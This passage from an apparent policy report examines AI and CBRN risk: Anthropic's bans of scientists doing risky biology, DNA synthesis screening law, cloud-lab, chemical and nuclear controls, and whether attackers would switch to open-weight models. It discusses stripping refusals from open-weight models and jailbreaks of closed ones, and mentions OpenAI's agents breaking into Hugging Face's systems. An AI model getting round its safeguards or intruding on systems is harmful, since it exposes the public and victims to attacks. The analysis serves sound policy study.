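Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, five of which involved biology. One was the bird flu project. The others were a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two projects on toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts and says that none of this work used its Fable or Mythos models.

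The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not "assert that they intended harm" or show that anyone would ever use the work to make a weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The cases are good evidence that people bring risky biology to AI models and that a developer can notice some of it, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic stopped a weapons programme. Some of the banned scientists may have been doing legitimate research.

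Anthropic did not disclose which institutions, countries and techniques were involved. Leong reports that the company did not want to endanger legitimate research by exposing the scientists. Withholding these details is defensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the bans were fair. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the account is false.

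Outsiders also cannot tell what happened after the bans. The scientists may have abandoned their projects, moved to another model or carried on without AI. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such misuse is. A government agency or independent auditor could read the case files in confidence and judge whether the evidence justified each ban. But the files would cover only people Anthropic had noticed, and it might miss a careful attacker who asked unremarkable questions about failed experiments.

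## What can stop an attempt outside the AI system?

Companies that sell DNA, chemicals or laboratory services can refuse a suspicious customer and report the order, and owners of radioactive and nuclear material can keep it locked up. These barriers are strongest for nuclear weapons. In biology they are still being built, and in the United States an important set of chemical rules has lapsed.

A weapon design cannot hurt anyone until somebody with materials, equipment and enough skill turns it into a substance or a device. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report called the boundary between design and physical weapon the "digital-to-physical frontier". Bajema and Zarka expect AI to affect weapons partly through technologies that cross this boundary, such as DNA synthesis and 3D printing. These technologies turn digital instructions into physical objects, so they are also good places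 for checks.

An attacker usually still needs something from somebody else. An order comes with a payment, a delivery address and often the name of an institution, all of which the seller can check. This check can work even when every AI safeguard has failed, because the seller doesn't need to know whether the design came from a chatbot, a colleague or a library.

### How gene synthesis screening works

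Gene synthesis companies make DNA and RNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. Researchers use the service to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests without needing a sample of the organism. An attacker could also use it to avoid needing a sample.

A company that makes DNA to order can check both the order and the customer. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how his own company and others do this. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

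Suppose a hospital orders a fragment of a dangerous virus to check that its diagnostic test works. The supplier flags the order, confirms that the hospital exists and that the buyer works there, and sends the fragment. The supplier should refuse a buyer who has no laboratory and gives a vague explanation. Its job is easier than an AI developer's because it has far fewer customers and can reasonably ask each of them who they are.

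For a long time, companies that sell synthetic DNA did not have to screen their orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* traces the industry's screening efforts to cases such as one in 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. It also notes that the US government issued guidance only twice, ten years apart, and had no means of enforcing it. The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agreed on a common procedure, but Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system".

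Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) warned that some American suppliers and many foreign ones did not screen. Callahan had seen the same kind of competition lower standards in online advertising, and it explains why companies like Gammack's are asking for regulation.

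Researchers have also exposed weaknesses in the screening software by using AI-designed variants of known proteins. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the researchers published the problem in October 2025. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. These fixes came quickly, but future ones will need funding and someone to make sure that suppliers install them.

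### The American rules after May 2025

In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned minimum sequence lengths for screening as 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from April 2025 and 50 from October 2026. The later stage would also have required suppliers to look for harmful sequences from organisms not on any official list, and for short orders that might belong together.

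President Trump interrupted this plan on 5 May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was also meant to extend screening to research that receives no federal money, which makes up an estimated 25 per cent of human pathogen research in the United States.

The replacement policy came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To get certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

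The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines, while the new policy requires them to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST, which also drafted the misuse guidance for AI developers, will write the technical standards and test both suppliers and screening systems. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

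These penalties apply to people who take federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, so the policy falls short of what the May 2025 order set out to do. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, but one that serves only private buyers has little reason to screen them.

The policy also takes effect in stages and is not fully in force until October 2027. NIST's part depends on available funding, and a future president could change the whole policy without Congress's approval.

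The May 2025 order led to a separate policy on research, which the White House science office approved on 20 July 2026. The policy replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research and on making pathogens more dangerous, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Unlike screening, which covers what scientists may buy, this policy covers which experiments they may do.

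Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers across the country. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill. In June, an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its supporters ranged from the heads of major AI laboratories to AI sceptics, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* (2026). NTI hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, when the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills.

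### The UK, the EU and everyone else

The British government published screening guidance in October 2024. It addresses every supplier and user in the country, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines, so its stated scope is wider than that of the American policy. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the guidance asks customers to say in advance if an order contains a sequence of concern, and asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and request updated details every 18 months. For some organisms, suppliers should also ask for proof that the buyer may legally have the sequence. But the guidance sets no penalty for suppliers that ignore it.

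The European Commission proposed binding rules on screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, complaining of "divergent or absent national rules". According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, anyone who sells a listed product, including online marketplaces, would have to verify the customer's identity and affiliation and assess whether there was a "legitimate need" for each purchase. Sellers would also have to refuse and report suspicious transactions and keep records for three years.

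If the EU adopts these rules, they would also apply to private buyers, unlike the American policy. The Commission was still publishing its supporting analysis in late May 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the gap* (2026). The act does not appear to have become law by the end of that year.

Elsewhere, the rules are often incomplete. France has added synthetic DNA to its list of controlled microorganisms and toxins but has not told suppliers how to screen for it. Singapore controls exports of synthetic DNA, but its law on domestic use lists only natural pathogens. Both examples come from *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

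### How much can screening catch?

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays what several American scientists told *Science* about the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but disliked the minimum length for screening, which leaves shorter pieces of DNA unchecked.

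Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised the more basic objection that the policy does not address the many ways scientists can alter organisms without starting from synthetic DNA. She also noted that it applies only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it.

Other laws cover the organisms themselves. In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by post, and the supplier's staff became suspicious when he rang to complain about the delay. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was not a crime. The United States has since required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to register, and the FBI checks the people who work with them. Harris's case is also a small piece of evidence for customer checks, because his behaviour gave him away.

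Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped to pay for the laboratory trial with beginners, has set demanding goals for DNA suppliers (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants buyers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

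A rough calculation shows why it matters to keep secret which suppliers screen. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and each catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 per cent chance of failing, while one who knew which suppliers did not screen would have almost none. This secrecy is hard to combine with certification, though, because honest laboratories have to know which suppliers they may use.

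Suppliers fell far short of these targets a few years ago. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered fragments of a past pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were not a working virus, and the test came before the new rules and the software repairs. Still, the result is a good reason for NIST to test suppliers instead of relying on their claims.

Monrad and colleagues no longer think that screening gene-length orders is enough by itself. New laboratory methods can use shorter pieces, and the screening software may need further changes because of AI agents. Their organisation has championed screening, but they say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

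### Cloud laboratories

Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions through software, then robots and staff carry out the experiments and return the results. Defense One reported in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security was worried about secret weapons work in these laboratories. The worry is reasonable because they sell the practical skill that most beginners lack. When Hong and colleagues gave beginners a good laboratory and AI advice, most still failed, but a cloud laboratory's customer does not need steady hands or the ability to tell whether cells are healthy.

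It is easy to exaggerate how far laboratory automation has gone. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Hindustan Times reports that this cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, but that people still had to keep the laboratory running. Improving a well-understood process is much easier than getting an unfamiliar organism to work, and the people who tend the robots may notice an odd request.

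The operator of a cloud laboratory is also well placed to check what a customer is doing, because it sees the materials, procedure and results as well as the sequence and customer details that a DNA supplier sees. The operator can confirm who the customer is and which institution is responsible for them, ask what the experiment is for, and see whether the requested work fits that purpose. If a customer approved for work on plant enzymes starts asking for something that infects human cells, staff can stop the job and ask why.

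No American or British law appears to require this specifically of cloud laboratories, so the checks depend mostly on each company. The proposed EU act would give laboratories and universities that handle listed products duties similar to those of sellers. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies, which do experiments for a fee. They expect to borrow from DNA screening, where companies have had years to learn which questions they can ask without driving away honest customers.

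### Chemicals and suspicious purchases

Chemical controls are older and backed by more law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans these weapons and sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary use they have. Member states must make the ban part of their criminal law, and international inspectors visit the plants that states declare. The Australia Group, made up of about 40 governments, coordinates export controls on precursors and equipment.

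These measures mainly target governments and large factories. A small group can try to buy what it needs in its own country, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Governments cannot simply ban such purchases, because many toxic chemicals and precursors have everyday uses in farming, cleaning and water treatment.

The EU and the UK therefore also regulate individual purchases. EU law restricts public access to some chemicals that can be used in home-made explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In the UK, members of the public need a licence to buy certain explosives precursors and poisons, and sellers must report suspicious purchases, thefts and losses. These rules were prompted more by concern about bombs than about nerve agents, but a seller who asks an evasive customer what the product is for may detect someone planning to make either.

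A case from Texas shows that such reports can work. In February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student, and a freight company separately alerted the local police. Investigators found that he was trying to build a bomb and had been researching targets. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, which in American law includes a bomb, and he received a life sentence. Each company had noticed only that a private individual wanted an industrial product sent to an odd address, and neither knew about the plot.

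The United States has lost its main programme for protecting dangerous chemicals where companies make and store them, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The standards applied to about 3,200 high-risk sites, whose owners had to write security plans, admit inspectors and submit staff names to be checked against a terrorist watch list. They also covered know-your-customer checks.

Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, can no longer inspect these sites, enforce their plans or check their staff against the watch list. It offers companies voluntary advice instead.

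Congress does not appear to have restored the programme by the end of 2026. Many sites have probably kept their fences and locks, since they had already paid for them. The loss of the watch-list checks is more certain, because a company cannot do those itself.

### Radioactive sources and nuclear material

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use strong radioactive sources, so security means protecting thousands of them in ordinary buildings. A code of conduct from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ranks sources in five categories by how much harm they could do. The code is not binding, but many countries have written its approach into law. US rules for the two most dangerous categories require background checks, physical security and a national register that tracks each source.

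The safest way to stop a thief or disloyal employee from taking a radioactive source from a hospital is to remove it. Many hospitals can replace the radioactive caesium machines they use to treat blood with X-ray machines, and the US government helps to pay for the exchange. Someone still has to store the removed caesium securely, because neglected sources are dangerous even without an attacker. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened a caesium source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died.

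Binding rules can fail too. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had bought radioactive material they should not have been able to get, though they refused delivery. The material fell below the two categories that the strictest rules cover.

Fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb, exists in far fewer places. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material obliges its members to protect civilian stocks, and IAEA inspectors check that governments without nuclear weapons are not diverting theirs. Since the early 1990s, many countries have given up all their weapons-usable material. But most of what remains is in military programmes, which the convention does not cover, and its security depends on the governments that own it.

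Police in Georgia seized small amounts of highly enriched uranium in 2003, 2006 and 2010, in each case far too little for a bomb. Although the police succeeded, the seizures also show that whoever was supposed to be guarding the uranium had failed. They came partly from undercover work against smugglers, which is pathway defeat in nearly the military sense.

AI makes the least difference to nuclear and radiological weapons because a lack of information was never an attacker's main obstacle. Bajema and Zarka summarise its effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". A better simulation may save a government's engineers some time, but they still need enriched uranium or plutonium. AI adds even less to radiological weapons, because the radioactive source is a finished object and advice about using it is of little help to somebody who cannot get one.

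AI could still help an attacker in minor ways, for instance by making a false company or document more convincing. A seller can easily counter this by checking the buyer's licence with the issuing authority.

### Which controls have stopped anyone?

| Control | Coverage | Legal force | Public evidence of stopping an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening, US | Federally funded buyers; new benchtop machines | Condition of funding; full force in October 2027 | No known case |
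| DNA screening, UK | All suppliers and users | Guidance | No known case |
| DNA screening, EU | All sellers of listed products | Proposed law | None yet possible |
| Cloud laboratory checks | Varies by company | Mostly voluntary | No known case |
| Chemical purchase controls | Listed chemicals; many common ones remain on sale | Binding in the EU and UK; US site security rules lapsed | Some, mostly against bombers |
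| Security of radioactive sources | Tightest for the most dangerous sources | National law; international code not binding | Recovered material, but intentions often unclear |
| Security of fissile material | Civilian stocks by treaty; military ones by their owners | Binding | Several seizures; no group has built a bomb |

There is no recorded case of DNA screening stopping an attempt to make a biological weapon, but this is weaker evidence against screening than it looks. Very few people have tried to make such a weapon, and fewer still would have needed synthetic DNA. Someone who knows that a supplier will ask questions may never place an order, and a supplier that turns a customer away seldom learns what the customer intended. The record also can't show that screening works.

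The nuclear record is longer but has a similar problem. No terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, most plausibly because the material is hard to get. But few groups have seriously tried, so lack of interest may be part of the reason. The controls also failed to stop a determined state, North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite inspections and sanctions.

Chance has played a part in many of the known successes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that American interceptions of dangerous biological material have depended more on luck than on planning, and that border officers can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. The article is an opinion piece, but its examples include unlicensed laboratories that the authorities found by accident.

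Supplier reports are the part of this system most likely to produce better evidence. Under the November policy, approved screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If the government published how many of those reports led to investigations and how many concerned honest scientists, people could begin to judge DNA screening by its results.

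## What if the attacker can turn to another model or source?

If the alternative is just as good, a developer's safeguards delay the attacker only by the time it takes to switch. People worry most about open-weight models, because nobody supervises a copy on a private computer. These models are about four months behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, according to the best-known estimate, and perhaps eight months behind according to others.

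### What survives when the weights are public

A company that runs its own model handles every request, so it can put a classifier between the user and the model, keep the conversations, check who the customer is and close an account. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of these controls. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), OpenAI will probably detect and ban a hacker who uses ChatGPT, but no company can see what a hacker does with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on his own machine.

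Refusal training changes a model's weights, so it stays in place when the weights are published, unless somebody undoes it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warned in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist ordinary prompts well. Honest users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

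Filtering the training data lasts longer because a user has to find and supply the missing knowledge. A licence that forbids weapons work also remains in force, but it stops only people who comply with it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have published it. To fix a flaw, they can only publish a better version and hope that people stop using the old one. Closed models have weaknesses too, but their developers can repair them for everyone at once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

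Some uses of open-weight models can be monitored. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can run classifiers and keep records. An attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent the computers himself. That leaves a payment record, though probably not a readable conversation.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

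Open-weight models probably lag behind the best closed models by more than the estimated four months. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) explains that Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the old leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. A model could therefore count as having caught up while probably still being worse. Companies also hold back some of their strongest closed models, so comparisons with published models understate the lag.

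Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen. Some of the extra lag may come from testers using hosting companies that run the open-weight models badly. CAISI's result is in between. It rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal to a closed OpenAI model from the previous December.

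Figures for biology are much rougher. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks. On a general biology benchmark run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, the open-weight Kimi K3 failed 74 attempts and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol failed 78, while the stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed 56 each. The benchmark counts refusals as failures, so the closed models may know more than these results show.

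Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier in dangerous biology. One should be feasible, because SecureBio calculates its Bio Capabilities Index by the same method as Epoch AI's index. The lag has been measured better for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

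Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may be one reason the lag is so short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of doing this with Anthropic's models. If distillation is common, a closed model's refusals may have a second benefit, because competitors cannot train on dangerous answers the model never gave.

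### What a few months can buy

The lag is the period when people can use a new ability only through a service that somebody controls. During that time, DNA suppliers can update their screening software, governments can test what the new model does, and vetted scientists can use it to work on vaccines and diagnostic tests. A developer can lengthen the period by giving these groups access before the public.

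Four months is enough time to update software, but not to introduce most laws. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026, for example, will take eleven months to come fully into force. Defenders therefore have to start preparing before a closed model acquires the dangerous ability. Testing closed models can help, because it gives an early indication of what anyone may be able to download next year.

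An average lag is also a poor guide to any particular case. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger weapons safeguards. In Epoch's table, Opus 4 scores 143.4, and an open-weight model that Alibaba released two months later scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and a general score does not measure weapons knowledge, but the safeguards may have given protection for only a very short time. Other leads have lasted longer, as with GPT-5, which scores only slightly lower than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released more than eight months after it.

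### How substitution weakens a safeguard

Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of obtaining a usable formula from ordinary sources, and an unguarded model raises this to 0.9. The developer then adds safeguards that bring the chance back to 0.3 for anyone with no alternative to the model. These figures are invented, and no real safeguards work this well.

If a share *s* of attackers uses an equally good unguarded source, the average chance is 0.3 × (1 − *s*) + 0.9 × *s*, or 0.3 + 0.6*s*. The last column of the table is for a weaker alternative model that gives a chance of 0.7.

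| Attackers with an unguarded source | Average chance if it is equally good | Average chance if it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The safeguards lose half of their effect when half of the attackers can switch to an equally good source, and all of it when every attacker can. But if the alternative is weaker because it lags behind the safeguarded model, the safeguards still help a little even when every attacker switches.

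Once one equally good unguarded model is freely available to everyone, the average is 0.9, and a second does not raise it, so the first developer to publish does nearly all the damage. Each later developer can truthfully say that publishing its own model adds no risk, which gives it less reason to hold back. Yet the average stays at 0.3 only if every developer holds back.

### Would attackers really switch?

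An attacker may not use another model even when one is available. People who defend safeguards on closed models argue that many attackers lack the skill or patience to find an open-weight model, get it running and remove its refusals.

Research on ordinary crime gives this some support. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks and lighting. In about a quarter of their observations, crime appeared to have moved elsewhere, and about as often it had also fallen nearby. But burglars are often opportunists, and someone who spends months planning a mass killing may be much more persistent.

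The AI cases are few and suggest different things. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, she opened a second ChatGPT account. This suggests that convenience mattered to her, although she may also have used other models without anyone knowing. The operator in Anthropic's military-institute case already had a way to access other companies' models. According to Axios, criminal hackers buy purpose-built malicious models and stolen access to commercial ones, and GLM-5.2 makes such purchases less necessary. There seems to be no study of how often people seeking CBRN weapons switch after a refusal.

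Switching may also take less skill than assumed in the argument. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous questions, so a user may not need to remove any refusals. When a model does refuse, one skilled person can remove its refusals and share the modified model with people who could not have done it themselves.

A bigger problem is that the people who cannot switch are probably the least dangerous. Suppose 50 skilled attackers can all switch, and each has a one in ten chance of turning a formula into an attack. Another 50 are unskilled and cannot switch, and each has a one in a hundred chance. With the same figures as before, safeguards reduce the number of people who get a formula from 90 to 60, but the expected number of attacks falls only from 4.95 to 4.65, or about 6 per cent.

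The result reverses if novice attackers are common enough. With 5,000 novices and still only 50 experts, the same safeguards prevent about 60 per cent of attacks. The value of safeguards on closed models therefore depends heavily on the ratio of novices to experts and on how often novices succeed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offers a little evidence on novices' success, but nobody knows how many would-be attackers of either kind there are.

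SecureBio concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are free. That is right for an attacker who starts with an open-weight model, but one who tries ChatGPT first may leave a record that leads to an investigation, even if he then switches to another model or source.

Attackers can also switch to another weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo did when its biological programme failed. Such a switch can still be a success for the defenders, because a person who gives up on a pathogen and buys a gun may kill people, but far fewer than an epidemic could.

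### Should developers publish the weights?

Callahan told GZERO Media that a model's content matters more than its openness. That makes sense for a model that never learned anything dangerous, because it contains little that an attacker could use. It makes less sense for a general model that can understand dangerous papers someone gives it, because the developer of an open-weight model can obstruct that help only with refusals, which users can remove.

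Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer may publish a model's weights only if it can show that the risks are manageable. Weak models would need little evidence, and the requirement would rise with capability. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published the proposal, wants government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods. It suggests building on UK AISI's "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each precise claim.

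The tests would have to measure what a model can do after somebody has removed its refusals. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable in biology as possible and concluded that the copy did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold. Such a test is a much better basis for an irreversible decision than counting how often the ordinary version refuses, though OpenAI had to assume that nobody else would train the model more effectively.

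The developer of a model that fails such a test can still offer it through a website or to vetted users while keeping the weights private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) notes that a growing number of companies offer biological design this way. It also warns that limited access can make it harder for outsiders to see what a model can do, which complicates decisions about governing it.

Tiered release works only if nearly every developer takes part. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. As the worked example shows, a single exception can undo most of the benefit. The proposal is sensible, but without agreement between the United States and China it would mostly restrain developers who are already careful.

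Supporters of openness want models that anyone can inspect and adapt. O'Brien and colleagues could test data filtering only because they had full control of their models, and a laboratory can keep confidential data in-house by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Open-weight models also help honest people whom closed models refuse. A vaccine researcher who gets no answer from Claude can ask Kimi instead, so substitution reduces the harm from overcautious safeguards as well as the protection that safeguards provide.

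Openness also helps competition, because open-weight models are much cheaper to use and let companies and governments avoid depending on a few American suppliers. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but they admit that there are few studies of open-weight AI itself. Commercial interests also affect the side that favors restrictions, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and would gain from limits on free rivals.

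The argument from defence has at least one real example. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

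His reply is stronger in biology than in hacking. A company can distribute a software fix within hours, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Researchers could also do much of the defensive work through trusted access to closed models, though this is less useful to those in small laboratories or in countries that American companies exclude.

### What open-weight developers do about CBRN risk

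There is little public evidence of CBRN safety work by the leading open-weight developers, especially those in China. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the American ones. Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own. According to The Next Web, Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

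Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3, though its concern was hacking. It delayed the release of the weights by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, after which Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence. British and American government testers also examined Kimi K3 before its weights were due to come out, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. These cases show that developers can leave time for outside tests before publishing weights, and they could do the same for biology.

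Some Chinese researchers have looked at CBRN risk directly. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone, and it said firmer conclusions would need more detailed work.

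Chinese law gives developers little reason to do that work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits China with binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which make its companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects. But Graham Webster of Stanford implied in The Next Web that those rules will probably do little about weapons, because they target political content and social stability.

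Western developers are inconsistent too. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The French company Mistral had by then published a framework for moderating what users type, but no tests of dangerous abilities. It has since released Shieldstral, a small classifier that anyone can attach to a model. Shieldstral helps honest companies that host open-weight models, but an attacker running his own copy of a model will leave it out.

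The EU's code of practice calls for developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can hardly monitor use afterwards. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open-weight models. Business decisions may matter more than either. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service, although the company published the weights of earlier Qwen models. If other leading developers also withhold the weights of their best models, open-weight models could fall further behind the best closed ones, even without new safety rules.

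## Is it better to intervene early or late?

Neither early nor late intervention is better in general. A barrier does the most good when it cuts an attacker's chance of success by a large fraction at a tolerable cost, and when someone notices the failed attempt. Early barriers usually cost less and cover more kinds of attack, while late ones affect fewer innocent people.

Some of the disagreement is about what "early" means. Specialists in nuclear terrorism count locking up uranium as early action, because it comes before a terrorist has the material to build a weapon. Callahan's scheme places the same measure in execution, the last stage.

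### The case for acting early

The Department of Defense favoured early action in 2014, partly because people's intentions can often still change. For much the same reason, Callahan was interested in stopping people before they had a formula.

Early action also covers more routes to an attack. A man who gives up the idea of mass murder will use neither a germ nor a gas, whereas a DNA supplier that screens every order perfectly cannot prevent a gas attack. Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) applied a similar principle to government spending. According to Potter's review of the book, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Levi favoured measures that work against both nuclear and ordinary terrorism, such as better intelligence and action against terrorist finance.

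Early intervention is also attractive because it can be cheaper. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse, each further refusal costs almost nothing, while an investigator has to spend time on every suspicious purchase. But the developer's costs don't include the harm to honest users whose questions go unanswered.

The strongest reason to act early is that some losses are irreversible. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) makes this argument about uranium and plutonium. Governments know where their stocks are, but material that has "walked out the door" could be anywhere, which Bunn thought made it a thousand times harder to find. He compared searching for it at the border to a football team defending its own goal line, with the line stretched over thousands of kilometres.

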